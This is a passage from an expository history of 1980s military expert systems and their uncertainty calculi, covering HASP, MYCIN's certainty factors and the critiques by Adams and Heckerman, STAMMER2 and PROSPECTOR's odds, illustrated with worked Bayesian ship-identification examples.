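# Expert Systems for Military Decision Support and Reasoning Under Uncertainty in the 1980s

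## Expert systems, military problems and the arithmetic of evidence

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from knowledge collected from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. In the 1980s the United States armed forces and their aerospace suppliers tried to use such programs to identify ships, radars and enemy units. The reports the programs received were often incomplete, doubtful or contradictory, so each program needed an uncertainty calculus, a set of rules for attaching numbers to doubtful statements and combining them. Researchers proposed several, including certainty factors, the odds used by the mineral-prospecting program PROSPECTOR, belief functions, fuzzy logic and belief networks. Much of the decade's debate was about whether a practical program could use ordinary probability theory, which was older than all of these.

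### Rules, facts and the inference engine

The rules of an expert system hold general knowledge, for example that a ship emitting a certain type of radar signal is probably a warship. The facts describe the case at hand, such as the position of a particular contact and the signal it is emitting. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules to the facts, finds rules whose "if" side matches the facts, adds their "then" sides to the facts, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. An engine can also work backward from a conclusion of interest to the rules that could establish it, and then to the facts those rules need, some of which the user may have to type in.

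An expert system kept its knowledge separate from the program that applied it, so an engineer could in principle add a rule about a new class of frigate without rewriting the program. The program could also list the rules behind a conclusion when an officer questioned it.

Herbert Rauch, an engineer at Lockheed, gave a definition typical of the time in *Probability Concepts For An Expert System Used For Data Fusion* (1984), describing expert systems as consultants for decision making in problems that may have no algorithmic solution and that people normally leave to specialists. Rauch also acknowledged that experts' knowledge was difficult to formalize, that systems were slow to build, and that their performance could drop abruptly outside their narrow field. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, used a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems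 that perform about as well as a human expert, or better, within a specified domain. Under that definition, a prototype does not count as an expert system until somebody has compared its performance with that of human experts.

### Why the armed forces wanted them

The military case for expert systems rested mostly on the volume of sensor data. Rauch wrote that increasingly sophisticated sensors were overwhelming existing methods of processing their output, and that interpreting it in time took a great deal of skilled labor. The proposed remedy was a modest program that would handle routine reports and free analysts for the rest. Engineers called the underlying task data fusion, which meant combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate.

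*Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes HASP, an early program for ocean surveillance. Stanford University and the firm Systems Control Technology began to study it in 1972 with support from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. HASP was meant to locate and classify every vessel within range of arrays of underwater microphones, most importantly submarines. Conventional statistical signal processing appeared to need an impractical amount of computing. Human analysts could do the work by reading sonograms, charts of sound energy by frequency over time. They matched a single ship's sound signature against stored references, but when several ships shared a channel, only highly skilled analysts could separate the signatures, partly by using what they already believed about the ships.

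Ship recognition was another scarce skill. Even experienced sailors could name only a small fraction of ship classes by sight, so identifying a surface ship through a submarine's periscope took two sailors, one calling out features such as the number of funnels while the other searched through pictures. By the late 1980s, proposed uses of expert systems went well beyond identification. The survey *Expert system technology for the military* covered allocating resources, troubleshooting electronic equipment, interpreting radar images, and estimating an adversary's location and intentions. DARPA (formerly ARPA) made battle management one of the goals of its Strategic Computing programme.

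### The kinds of doubt in a military report

A single number attached to a report can represent several kinds of doubt, and much of the later disagreement about methods arose because people had different kinds in mind.

The most familiar source of uncertainty is sensor noise. In the ocean HASP monitored, storms and marine animals added to the sound of distant ships, and the paths sound traveled changed with the hour and the season. Sound from one ship could seem to arrive from many directions at once, and sounds from different bearings could seem to come from one source.

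A source can also be unreliable for reasons that have little to do with physics. HASP used intelligence reports and reports from other arrays as well as acoustic data, and a report that a vessel of a certain class was due in the area was only as reliable as its source. Rauch considered three reports on the same building site: daytime photographs from an aircraft, a radar image from a night overflight, and a distant observer's account. All three bear on the same question, so Rauch averaged them, giving less weight to those with larger expected errors. If the photographs give a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.1, and the observer gives 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, the photographs get four times the observer's weight and the combined probability is 0.82. The calculation changes if the errors are correlated, as they would be if the observer had already seen the photographs.

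Some rules are usually, but not always, true. One HASP rule applied when a new segment of sound matched an earlier one from a source that had gone silent. If the source had disappeared less than 30 minutes before, the program concluded with confidence 0.5 that it had picked up the same source again. Nii and colleagues called such weights an informal measure of confidence, so the 0.5 should not be read as a measured frequency. The builders of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, met the same problem. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recalled that their medical experts kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they stated rules.

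Vague words are a separate difficulty. MYCIN's users had to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and their answer was useful only if they and the rule's author meant the same thing by the word. Rauch's military example includes a similarly vague phrase, "extensive preparation" for a missile launcher. Two photo interpreters could agree on every visible detail of a site and still disagree on whether the preparation was extensive, and better images would not resolve the disagreement.

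Deliberate deception has no real parallel in medicine, since bacteria do not try to mislead a diagnostic system. A warship's captain can switch off a radar, imitate a merchant ship's signal or keep to the shipping lanes to avoid being identified. Nii and colleagues compared HASP's task to bugging an embassy party where the guests of most interest speak in low voices and move furtively.

Last, the true situation may be one that nobody listed. A program that must choose between "warship" and "merchant ship" has no category for a trawler that a navy has fitted with listening equipment.

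### Bayes' rule and the ship contact

Probability theory has a standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. For example, a patrol has a radar contact that is either a warship or a merchant ship. In these waters one contact in five is a warship, so the probability of a warship is 0.2 before any report arrives. This is the prior probability, the probability of a hypothesis before one considers the evidence.

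Two reports come in. Report A is that the contact is emitting a certain type of radar signal. Report B is that its course lies outside the merchant lanes. Warships and merchant ships produce these reports with different probabilities:

| Report | Probability if warship | Probability if merchant | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: type of radar emission | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| B: course outside merchant lanes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |

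The likelihood ratio in the last column is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule takes its simplest form when one works with odds instead of probabilities. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a prior of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

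The probability of a warship given report A is P(A | warship) × P(warship) / P(A), and the expression for a merchant ship has the same form. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(A), the overall probability of receiving the report, which is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

Report A multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. Report B multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 3/4, or 0.75. Counting ships gives the same result. Of 1,000 contacts, 200 are warships, and 200 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 96 of them produce both reports. The other 800 are merchant ships, and 800 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 32 of them produce both. Warships therefore make up 96 of the 128 contacts that produce both reports, or 0.75.

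The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1878 to use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence". Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, so each report adds its weight to a running total. This suits a rule-based program well, since each rule can have one number and the engine only has to add them.

Multiplying 4 by 3 is valid only if the two reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the hypothesis is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. They need not be independent before that. In the example, report A raises the probability of report B from 0.28 to 0.4, because it makes a warship more likely and warships leave the lanes more often. If the contact is already known to be a warship, however, the probability of report B stays at 0.6 after report A. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison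 of Three Inference Methods* states that the evidence must be independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation.

The second half of that requirement is easy to violate without noticing, because "not a warship" can cover very different ships. Suppose half the merchant ships are trawlers, each of which produces report A with probability 0.4 and report B with probability 0.4, independently, and the other half are tankers that never produce either. Each report still has probability 0.2 over all merchant ships, so an engineer could not detect this mix of ships from the table. But 64 merchant ships in the 1,000 now produce both reports instead of 32, and the probability of a warship is 96/160, or 0.6.

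Rauch showed how much dependence can matter in a related calculation. A rule about a missile launcher has two conditions, that a class of radar is transmitting and that an image shows extensive preparation, and each has probability 0.5. The probability that both hold is 0.25 if they are independent, 0.5 if they always occur together, and zero if they never do. For the ship contact, if the numbers in the table are fixed and nothing is assumed about dependence, the probability can be anything from one third to 1. The figure 0.75 therefore depends heavily on the assumption of conditional independence.

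The result also depends on the prior. The same two reports would give a probability of about 0.39 if only one contact in twenty were a warship, and 0.92 if an analyst declined to state a prior and treated the two classes as equally likely. This is a reason to record the probability of the report given the ship, as the table does, instead of the probability of the ship given the report, which changes with the traffic. The probability of the report given the ship depends mainly on what equipment ships carry and how they sail. Report A alone gives a probability of 0.5 that the contact here is a warship, but only about 0.17 where one contact in twenty is a warship, so a rule of the form "if this emission, then warship, 0.5" would need rewriting for every patrol area. Henrion and colleagues made the same point about diseases and symptoms.

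Bayes' rule handles some kinds of doubt in military reports better than others. Noise is easy to represent, since a poorer sensor has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Deception is harder because it changes the likelihoods themselves. If warship captains learn to imitate merchant emissions until only 20 percent of warships produce report A, its ratio falls to 1 and the report becomes worthless, but a program with the old table would still multiply the odds by 4. A possibility missing from the list of hypotheses is a worse problem, because the rule divides all the probability among those listed. If the list contains only warship and merchant ship, the program must divide the probability between them even when the vessel is the listening trawler.

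### Why early builders thought full probability impractical

The ship contact needs five numbers. Larger problems need vastly more if one assumes nothing about independence. For n yes-or-no hypotheses, any combination of which may be true, and m yes-or-no findings, Henrion and colleagues counted 2^n − 1 prior probabilities and 2^n × (2^m − 1) conditional probabilities for the findings. With ten of each, the total is 1,048,575. They judged the general approach impractical beyond two or three hypotheses and findings.

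Assuming that exactly one hypothesis is true and that the findings are conditionally independent given each hypothesis reduces the number of probabilities needed for ten hypotheses and ten findings to 109. Several medical programs of the 1960s and 1970s made these assumptions, and some did very well. One by de Dombal and colleagues averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, against 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians. Interest in the approach still faded in the early 1970s. Henrion and colleagues attribute this partly to poor user interfaces and partly to the assumptions, which critics mocked as "Idiot's Bayes". Assuming a single true hypothesis would also have been awkward for HASP, where one channel could contain several ships.

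Builders also lacked data. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, observed that without adequate statistical samples a system has to rely on the subjective judgment of experts, and that most artificial intelligence programs had therefore turned to intuitive methods. The difficulty looks especially severe for the military, since there are no frequency data for a war that has not happened. Defenders of probability replied that this objection confuses frequency with a second meaning of probability, a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. A probability in this subjective sense can be stated with little or no data, then revised by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The reply seems right on this point, because an expert who can offer a confidence of 0.5 for a rule can also offer a probability. The expert's number may still be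 inaccurate, but the rival methods relied on the same experts.

Getting numbers from the experts was also a practical obstacle. MYCIN's builders first planned to attach probabilities to their rules but gave up the idea. Buchanan and Shortliffe reported that by 1976 they had considered a version with prior probabilities. They never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was already performing well. Some of the group also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more, even if that was less sound in theory. According to Henrion and colleagues, the developers of both MYCIN and PROSPECTOR originally intended their schemes to approximate a probabilistic ideal that they believed they could not reach.

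## Certainty factors, from MYCIN to naval contact identification

MYCIN attached a single number to each rule, a certainty factor from -1 to 1. A positive factor meant that the rule's evidence raised belief in the conclusion, a negative factor meant that it lowered belief, and 0 meant that it had no effect. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN as a doctoral student at Stanford, and Bruce Buchanan published the scheme in 1975. Buchanan and two members of Shortliffe's thesis committee had urged him to give the weights a formal basis, and he spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science to find one. The scheme later spread through EMYCIN, MYCIN's inference engine without the medical rules, which let engineers load rules about other subjects.

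### Why MYCIN's authors avoided probability

Shortliffe and Buchanan objected to probability partly because data was missing, but also because they thought it misrepresented what physicians meant by their numbers. A physician might agree that a laboratory finding supported a diagnosis of streptococcus with strength 0.7, but not that it supported "not streptococcus" with strength 0.3. If these numbers were probabilities, the second statement seemed to follow from the first, because the two must add up to 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan turned instead to confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how far evidence supports a hypothesis, and measured evidence for a conclusion separately from evidence against it.

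The physician's refusal is reasonable and consistent with probability theory. In the ship example, report A (the radar emission) lowers the probability of a merchant ship from 0.8 to 0.5, so by Bayes' rule an officer is right to deny that the report supports "merchant ship". The difficulty comes from using one number both for how probable a conclusion now is and for how much the evidence has changed its probability. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, called a measure of that change a belief update. A certainty factor is a belief update, but many people who used certainty factors read them as probabilities.

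### The definition and the combining rules

The 1975 definition starts from two quantities. When evidence e makes hypothesis h more probable, the measure of belief is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

When the evidence makes h less probable, the measure of disbelief is the share of the existing belief that it removes:

MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h)

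The certainty factor is MB − MD. For a single piece of evidence one of the two is always zero.

In practice MYCIN did not compute factors from probabilities. Physicians supplied a factor for each rule, and the program combined them as follows.

| Situation | Resulting certainty factor |
|---|---|
| A rule requires x AND y | the smaller of x and y |
| A rule requires x OR y | the larger of x and y |
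| A rule of strength r has a condition with factor c | r × c, or 0 if c is negative |
| Two rules support one conclusion, with factors x and y | x + y − xy |
| Two rules oppose one conclusion, with factors x and y | x + y + xy |
| One rule supports the conclusion and one opposes it | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller factor, ignoring signs) |

Suppose a rule concludes "warship" with strength 0.5 if a contact emits a particular radar signal and lies outside the merchant lanes. If the operator's certainty is 0.8 about the signal and 0.6 about the position, the two conditions together get the lower value, 0.6, and the conclusion gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If another rule supports "warship" with 0.4, the total becomes 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.58. The second rule closes 0.4 of the gap between 0.3 and 1, so supporting evidence can bring the total close to 1 but never past it.

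The last line of the table is a revised formula. The original scheme added up all the evidence for a conclusion, added up all the evidence against it, and subtracted, so a single contrary rule could cancel a great deal of support. If many rules had built belief up to 0.99 and one rule opposed the conclusion with 0.8, subtraction left only 0.19, while the revised formula gives 0.95.

### The ship contact under the original definition

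The prior probability of a warship is 0.2, and report A alone raises it to 0.5, so the certainty factor of A is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375. Report B, the course outside the merchant lanes, alone raises the probability to 0.429, so its factor is 0.286. MYCIN's formula combines the two factors into 0.375 + 0.286 − 0.107 = 0.554.

A certainty factor of 0.554 removes that fraction of the original doubt of 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.643. Bayes' rule gave 0.75 from the same numbers, which corresponds to a factor of 0.688. The definition and the combining formula therefore cannot both be right for this contact.

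J. Barclay Adams had located the source of this kind of error a year after the scheme appeared. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) showed that much of MYCIN's arithmetic was ordinary probability theory under two assumptions that Shortliffe and Buchanan had not stated. The first is that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. The second is that they are independent in the population as a whole.

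MYCIN's formula assumes that the two reports are independent both within each class of ship and over all contacts. The ship example satisfies the first assumption but not the second. Of 1,000 contacts, 320 produce report A and 280 produce report B. If the reports were independent over all contacts, 0.32 × 0.28 × 1,000 = 89.6 contacts would produce both. The true number is 128, because warships tend to produce both reports. MYCIN's formula in effect divides the 32 merchant ships that produce both reports by 89.6 instead of 128, which gives merchant ships a share of 0.357 and leaves 0.643 for warships. The second assumption cannot hold here, because 96 warships produce both reports, which is more than the 89.6 contacts it predicts in total.

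Pieces of evidence that bear on the same hypothesis are seldom independent over the whole population, since the hypothesis links them. Adams calculated how tightly the assumption of independence limits the measures of belief. If a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and one finding has a measure of belief of 0.7, any second finding that is independent in the required way must have a measure below 0.04. If one finding proves the disease, no other independent finding can have any diagnostic value. Physicians who assigned factors rule by rule had no way to notice that they were breaking these limits.

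Adams also objected to MYCIN's other formulas. Taking the smaller factor for AND and the larger for OR assumes a great deal about how the hypotheses are related. If a program gives "frigate" 0.4 and "destroyer" 0.4, the AND rule gives "frigate and destroyer" 0.4, though no ship is both. The OR rule also gives "frigate or destroyer" 0.4, though it should be better supported than either alone. Adams found conditions under which multiplying probabilities along a chain of rules is correct, but MYCIN's multiplication of certainty factors did not follow from those conditions or from any other natural set.

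The factors could also put hypotheses in the wrong order. Adams gave an example in which evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. MYCIN used the factors to decide which hypotheses to act on. In a naval program that ranked contacts by threat, the same fault would favor contacts whose probability of being hostile had risen most, even if others were more likely to be hostile.

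Adams accepted that MYCIN worked well despite all this, and suggested that this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Adams thought the method could not do as well in many other fields.

### Heckerman's reinterpretation

In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), David Heckerman gave another reason to abandon the original definition: it makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives. For example, a hypothesis might have a prior probability of 0.4, with one piece of evidence that has a factor of 0.7 and another that has a factor of -0.5. If the favorable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavorable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The results differ because the definition measures the effect of favorable evidence as a fraction of the distance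 left to 1, and that of unfavorable evidence as a fraction of the distance left to 0.

Heckerman set the definition aside and started from the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted certainty factors to have, for example that the order of the evidence should not matter and that a factor of 0 should change nothing. He also required equal and opposite factors to cancel, which Shortliffe and Buchanan had noticed only as a consequence of their combining formula. A further requirement, which they had taken for granted, he called modularity: the factor for a piece of evidence should stay the same whatever other evidence has already come in. He then proved that any function of the prior and posterior probabilities with these properties must be a rescaled likelihood ratio. The rescaling that fits MYCIN's own formula exactly is:

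CF = (likelihood ratio − 1) / likelihood ratio, if the ratio is 1 or more

CF = likelihood ratio − 1, if the ratio is less than 1

Report A has a likelihood ratio of 4, so its certainty factor becomes 3/4, or 0.75. Report B has a ratio of 3, so its factor becomes 2/3, or 0.667. MYCIN's formula, x + y − xy, combines them into 0.75 + 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.917, or 11/12. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 12, the product of 4 and 3, and so to the probability of 0.75 that Bayes' rule gave. The match is exact because 1 − CF is now the inverse of the likelihood ratio, and the formula multiplies these inverses.

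The revised formula for conflicting evidence works too. Suppose a third report says that the contact keeps a steady speed, and that this is half as probable for a warship as for a merchant ship. The report's ratio is 0.5 and its factor is -0.5. Combining it with the earlier factor of 0.917, which corresponds to a ratio of 12, gives 0.417 / 0.5 = 0.833. This corresponds to a ratio of 6, or 12 × 0.5. The older method of subtraction would have given 0.417, a ratio of only 1.7.

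This reading also removes the prior from the rule. If the patrol moves to waters where one contact in twenty is a warship, the factor of report A falls from 0.375 to 0.13 under the 1975 definition but stays at 0.75 under Heckerman's. The program uses the prior only once, when it converts the combined factor into a probability.

The drawback is that experts have to supply the right number. Heckerman showed that infinitely many rescalings satisfy the properties, each with its own combining formula. Under one of them, (ratio − 1) / (ratio + 1), the combining formula is very close to MYCIN's, but a factor of 0.75 stands for a ratio of 7 instead of 4. An expert's "0.75" is therefore unusable without a definition. MYCIN's builders had asked experts questions such as how strongly they believed the hypothesis given the evidence, and the answers were closer to probabilities than to updates.

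For the ship contact, an officer who hears such a question may give 0.5 for report A and 0.429 for report B, which are the correct probabilities of a warship after each report alone. Treated as certainty factors, these numbers correspond to ratios of 2 and 1.75, and the program would reach a probability of 0.467 when the right answer is 0.75. Heckerman proposed asking for the two probabilities of the evidence directly, or asking the expert to imagine starting from even odds. From even odds, report A raises the probability of a warship to 0.8, which gives a ratio of 4.

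### When the reinterpretation holds

Modularity is equivalent to the conditional independence that allowed the multiplication of 4 by 3. Certainty factors therefore make the same assumption that critics mocked in the probabilistic programs of the 1960s and 1970s.

A less obvious restriction is that the method cannot handle more than two mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case, such as warship, merchant ship and trawler. Modularity requires the probability of report A among ships that are not warships to stay the same whatever other evidence has arrived. Suppose one sighting would rule out a trawler and another would rule out a merchant ship. After the first, every contact that is not a warship is a merchant ship, and after the second, every such contact is a trawler. Merchant ships and trawlers must therefore produce report A equally often. The same argument applies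 to every other report, so the program could never have evidence for distinguishing merchant ships from trawlers.

The formulas for AND and OR also violate conditional independence, and Heckerman advised against using them at all. He also assumed that the network of rules forms a tree, so that evidence does not reach the same conclusion by several routes. MYCIN's rules did not form a tree, so the program used extra procedures to handle this.

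In MYCIN, a rule from E to H has one factor, for the case where E is true. When chaining rules, MYCIN in effect assumed that a false E has no bearing on H. This cannot be right if E is evidence about H, because a radar emission that is more common among warships must be absent more often among merchant ships. Heckerman concluded that each rule in a chain needs a second factor, for the case where its condition is false, and that MYCIN's chaining formula has no probabilistic interpretation.

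An operator's doubtful identification of the radar emission shows the difference. Suppose the operator reports the type in question three times as often when it is present as when it is not. The presence of the emission has a ratio of 4 for "warship" and its absence a ratio of 0.25. Probability theory then gives the operator's report a ratio of (3 × 0.8 + 0.2) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 1.86, and the probability of a warship rises from 0.2 to 0.32. MYCIN's chaining formula gives a close result: it multiplies 0.75 by 0.667 to get 0.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 2 and a probability of 0.33. But if the operator reports that the emission is *not* of this type, and is equally reliable about that, the probability of a warship should fall to 0.12. MYCIN's formula leaves it at 0.2 because it treats a negative condition as no evidence, so a program built this way would be slow to clear harmless contacts.

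In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion compared the formulas on a simple rule with two conditions and found that, under some settings, making the rule stronger made its conclusion less probable.

MYCIN violated several of Heckerman's conditions but still performed as well as specialists in its field. Heckerman thought that careful treatment of uncertainty might not have been critical to MYCIN, whose results depended little on the exact values of its certainty factors. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, MYCIN's success was weak evidence that certainty factors would work in other programs.

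Heckerman still found updates useful once they were understood as probabilities. A program can naturally explain a conclusion by showing its user the weight of each piece of evidence. An update is also a better way to enter a doubtful observation, because the user and the program may start from different priors. By 1989 Schocken and Kleindorfer, in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language*, treated certainty factors as one of several dialects of Bayesian updating and credited Heckerman with most of what researchers knew about whether the method was sound.

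People kept using the certainty-factor model despite these criticisms. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an article in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, called it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Shortliffe came to agree with the critics, and in a 1992 review he and Heckerman described the model's limitations and recommended belief networks, which they thought overcame many of them.

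### STAMMER2 and the merchant ship

The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego was using similar formulas by 1979. Its program STAMMER2 (System for Tactical Assessment of Multisource Messages, Even Radar) identified objects detected by a Navy ship's sensors. The original STAMMER had concentrated on recognizing merchant ships from radar contacts and outside messages. A Navy officer's thesis, *Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Program STAMMER2 in the Tactical Situation Assessment* (Ferranti, 1981), described the intended user as the tactical action officer, who had to make sense of all the ship's sensor reports at once and could release weapons when the captain was absent.

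The rules were simple judgments about how merchant ships behave. Dillard (1982), in *Computing Probability Masses in Rule-Based Systems*, a report from the Center, listed several:

- A contact faster than 25 knots or slower than 9 is somewhat unlikely to be a merchant ship.
- A contact that changes course or speed is probably not a merchant ship.
- A contact outside the merchant lanes is probably not a merchant ship.
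- A contact that no previously sighted hostile ship could have reached is somewhat likely to be a merchant ship.

Each rule had a confidence between -1 and 1. A conclusion that depended on several conditions joined by AND took the smallest of their confidences, as in MYCIN.

A physician consulted MYCIN about a patient and answered its questions, whereas STAMMER2 received a stream of unsolicited messages, some of them out of order, and a later message could contradict an earlier one. Bechtel (1981) explained in *STAMMER2* that the program stored the rules and facts behind each conclusion but not its confidence, which it recalculated when the officer asked. A later report could therefore overturn an earlier conclusion. If a message satisfied only some of a rule's conditions, the program held the half-finished rule until the missing information arrived. Its UNLESS operator let it draw a default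 conclusion from the absence of information. The officer could ask why the program had reached a conclusion and see the rules involved.

In Dillard's experiments, the rule about merchant lanes had a weight of 0.3 against "merchant ship", and the rule about course changes had a weight of 0.6. MYCIN's formula would combine these into -0.72, which Heckerman's interpretation equates with a likelihood ratio of 0.28. In waters where four contacts in five are merchant ships, that ratio lowers the odds on a merchant ship from 4 to 1.12, which is still a probability of 0.53. An officer who took -0.72 as the overall belief would have wrongly concluded that the contact was probably not a merchant ship.

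The rules are also unlikely to be independent. A merchant ship steering around a storm would both leave its lane and change course, and the program would count these as separate evidence even though they have the same cause. Dillard noted that several radar measurements depend on one another, and that later measurements of the same ship should sometimes replace earlier ones instead of adding to them.

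Dillard's main complaint was that the formulas, though adequate for simple scenarios, could not keep the program's conclusions consistent when it had to choose among more than a very few ship types. STAMMER2 calculated its confidence in "merchant ship" and "submarine" separately, so evidence that a contact was a submarine did not lower its confidence that it was a merchant ship, although no ship can be both. These conflicts multiply as the number of types grows. If three types are equally probable at the start and a different rule supports each with a certainty factor of 0.75, each type ends up with a probability of two thirds, and the three probabilities add up to 2.

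Dillard wanted to distinguish 18 kinds of contact, from aircraft carriers and frigates to fishing boats and floating debris, and replaced the MYCIN-like formulas with belief functions. Three years later, Heckerman's proof provided the theoretical explanation. Certainty factors can have a consistent probabilistic meaning for a question with two answers, such as whether a contact is a merchant ship, but a navy also needs to know which of many types of ship it is.

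## PROSPECTOR's odds and its use in weapon allocation

Since 1976, a rival scheme had included the second number that Heckerman found missing from MYCIN's rules. Duda and colleagues at the research institute SRI designed the scheme for PROSPECTOR, a program that advised geologists on where to look for ore. They wanted to keep some of the rigor of Bayes' rule while relying on experts' judgment for all the numbers. PROSPECTOR became famous in 1982, when its developers reported a verified mineral strike.

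### Two strengths for each rule

PROSPECTOR stored its knowledge as a network of propositions, each with a prior probability. Each rule linked a piece of evidence to a hypothesis, and two likelihood ratios gave the rule's strength. The program multiplied the odds on the hypothesis by the first ratio if the evidence was present and by the second if it was absent.

For the ship contact, report A has strengths of 4 and 0.25. Report B has strengths of 3 and 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, since 40 percent of warships and 80 percent of merchant ships keep to the lanes.

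| | Report A: radar emission | Report B: outside merchant lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Strength if present | 4 | 3 |
| Strength if absent | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Prior probability of the report | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Probability of a warship if present | 0.5 | 0.429 |
| Probability of a warship if absent | 0.059 | 0.111 |

If both reports are present, the probability of a warship is 0.75, the same result as Bayes' rule. If the emission is present but the contact is inside the lanes, the prior odds of 0.25 become 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, or a probability of one third. If both are absent, the probability falls to 0.03, so a program built this way can clear a harmless contact.

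The multiplication again assumes that the reports are conditionally independent. Slagle and Halpern (1982) warned in *An Intelligent Control Strategy for Computer Consultation* that the method breaks down if the hypotheses are also mutually exclusive and cover every case, a result Pednault, Zucker and Muresan had published in 1981. Heckerman later found the same restriction in certainty factors.

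### Evidence the operator is unsure of

A radar operator may be only 66 percent sure that the emission is of the type in question. The probability of a warship should then lie between 0.5, the value for a definite emission, and 0.059, the value for no emission. Weighting the two by the operator's belief gives 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.059 = 0.35.

This calculation is exact if the operator's observation bears on the type of ship only through the emission. The probability of a warship rises in a straight line from 0.059 to 0.5 as the operator's belief in the emission rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.2 when the operator's belief is 0.32, the prior probability of the emission, so an operator who has learned nothing leaves the estimate unchanged.

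To combine the doubtful report with others, the program converts it into an effective likelihood ratio. A probability of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 0.538, which is 2.15 times the prior odds of 0.25, so report A's likelihood ratio is 2.15 instead of 4. If report B is certain, the odds are 0.25 × 2.15 × 3 = 1.62, and the probability of a warship is 0.62.

The same step updates conclusions further up the network. If half of all warships in the area are shadowing a convoy and no merchant ship is, the next rule uses the new probability of a warship, 0.35, in place of the operator's 0.66. The probability that the contact is shadowing the convoy then rises from 0.1 to 0.175.

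The operator has to understand that the 66 percent in PROSPECTOR's formula must be a probability that already allows for how rare the emission is. If the operator judges only by the look of the signal and finds that it favors this type by about two to one, that judgment is a likelihood ratio. Starting from the prior of 0.32, that ratio makes the emission only 48 percent probable, and the probability of a warship is then 0.27 instead of 0.35.

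### Inconsistent priors

The numbers in the table are consistent because they all come from the same population of ships. Any three of the four numbers (the prior probability of a warship, the prior probability of the emission and the two strengths) determine the fourth, so an expert who estimates them one at a time will rarely produce a consistent set.

Suppose an officer gets the strengths and the prior for warships right but guesses that half of all contacts produce the emission, when the other numbers imply 32 percent. If the operator has no information about the emission, its probability stays at the stated prior of 0.5, and the straight-line interpolation raises the probability of a warship from 0.2 to 0.28 without any evidence. Ten such rules, all with unanswered questions, would raise it to about 0.95.

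A more common inconsistency arises when experts say that a finding matters if present but means nothing if absent, which amounts to strengths of 4 and 1. Probability theory does not allow this, as Heckerman pointed out about MYCIN's chaining of rules.

For a single rule, an engineer could easily discard one of the four numbers and calculate it from the other three. But a piece of evidence may bear on several hypotheses, and each rule would then require its own value for the same prior.

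Duda and colleagues let the inconsistent numbers stand and bent the line. It still runs from the value for absent evidence to the value for present evidence, but it now passes through the point where both the evidence and the hypothesis have their stated priors. Slagle and Halpern give the formulas for the two halves. With e for the prior of the evidence, h for the prior of the hypothesis and p for the user's current probability of the evidence, they are:

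If p is e or more: h + (p − e) × (value if present − h) / (1 − e)

If p is less than e: value if absent + p × (h − value if absent) / e

The bend in the line guarantees that an unanswered question leaves the odds unchanged, which is essential because the program starts with nearly all its questions unanswered. It also accommodates the expert who gives strengths of 4 and 1, because the left half of the line is then flat.

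The drawback is that some answers are wrong. With the officer's mistaken prior of 0.5 for the emission, an operator who is 66 percent sure of the emission moves the probability of a warship to 0.296 instead of 0.35. The estimate is also inconsistent with the program's later updates. If the operator later settles the question, the probability will move to 0.5 if the emission is present or 0.059 if it is absent. The average of the two, weighted by the operator's belief, is 0.35, so an officer could predict before any new evidence came in that the estimate would rise on average. With the flat left half, an operator who is certain that the emission is absent leaves the probability of a warship at 0.2, when it should fall to 0.059.

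### Conditions joined by AND and OR

For a rule with several conditions, PROSPECTOR took the smallest of their probabilities for AND and the largest for OR. MYCIN did the same, but with values that were not probabilities. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues, who measured the method's errors at McDonnell Douglas, show in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* that PROSPECTOR then put the result into its interpolation formula as if it were a single piece of evidence.

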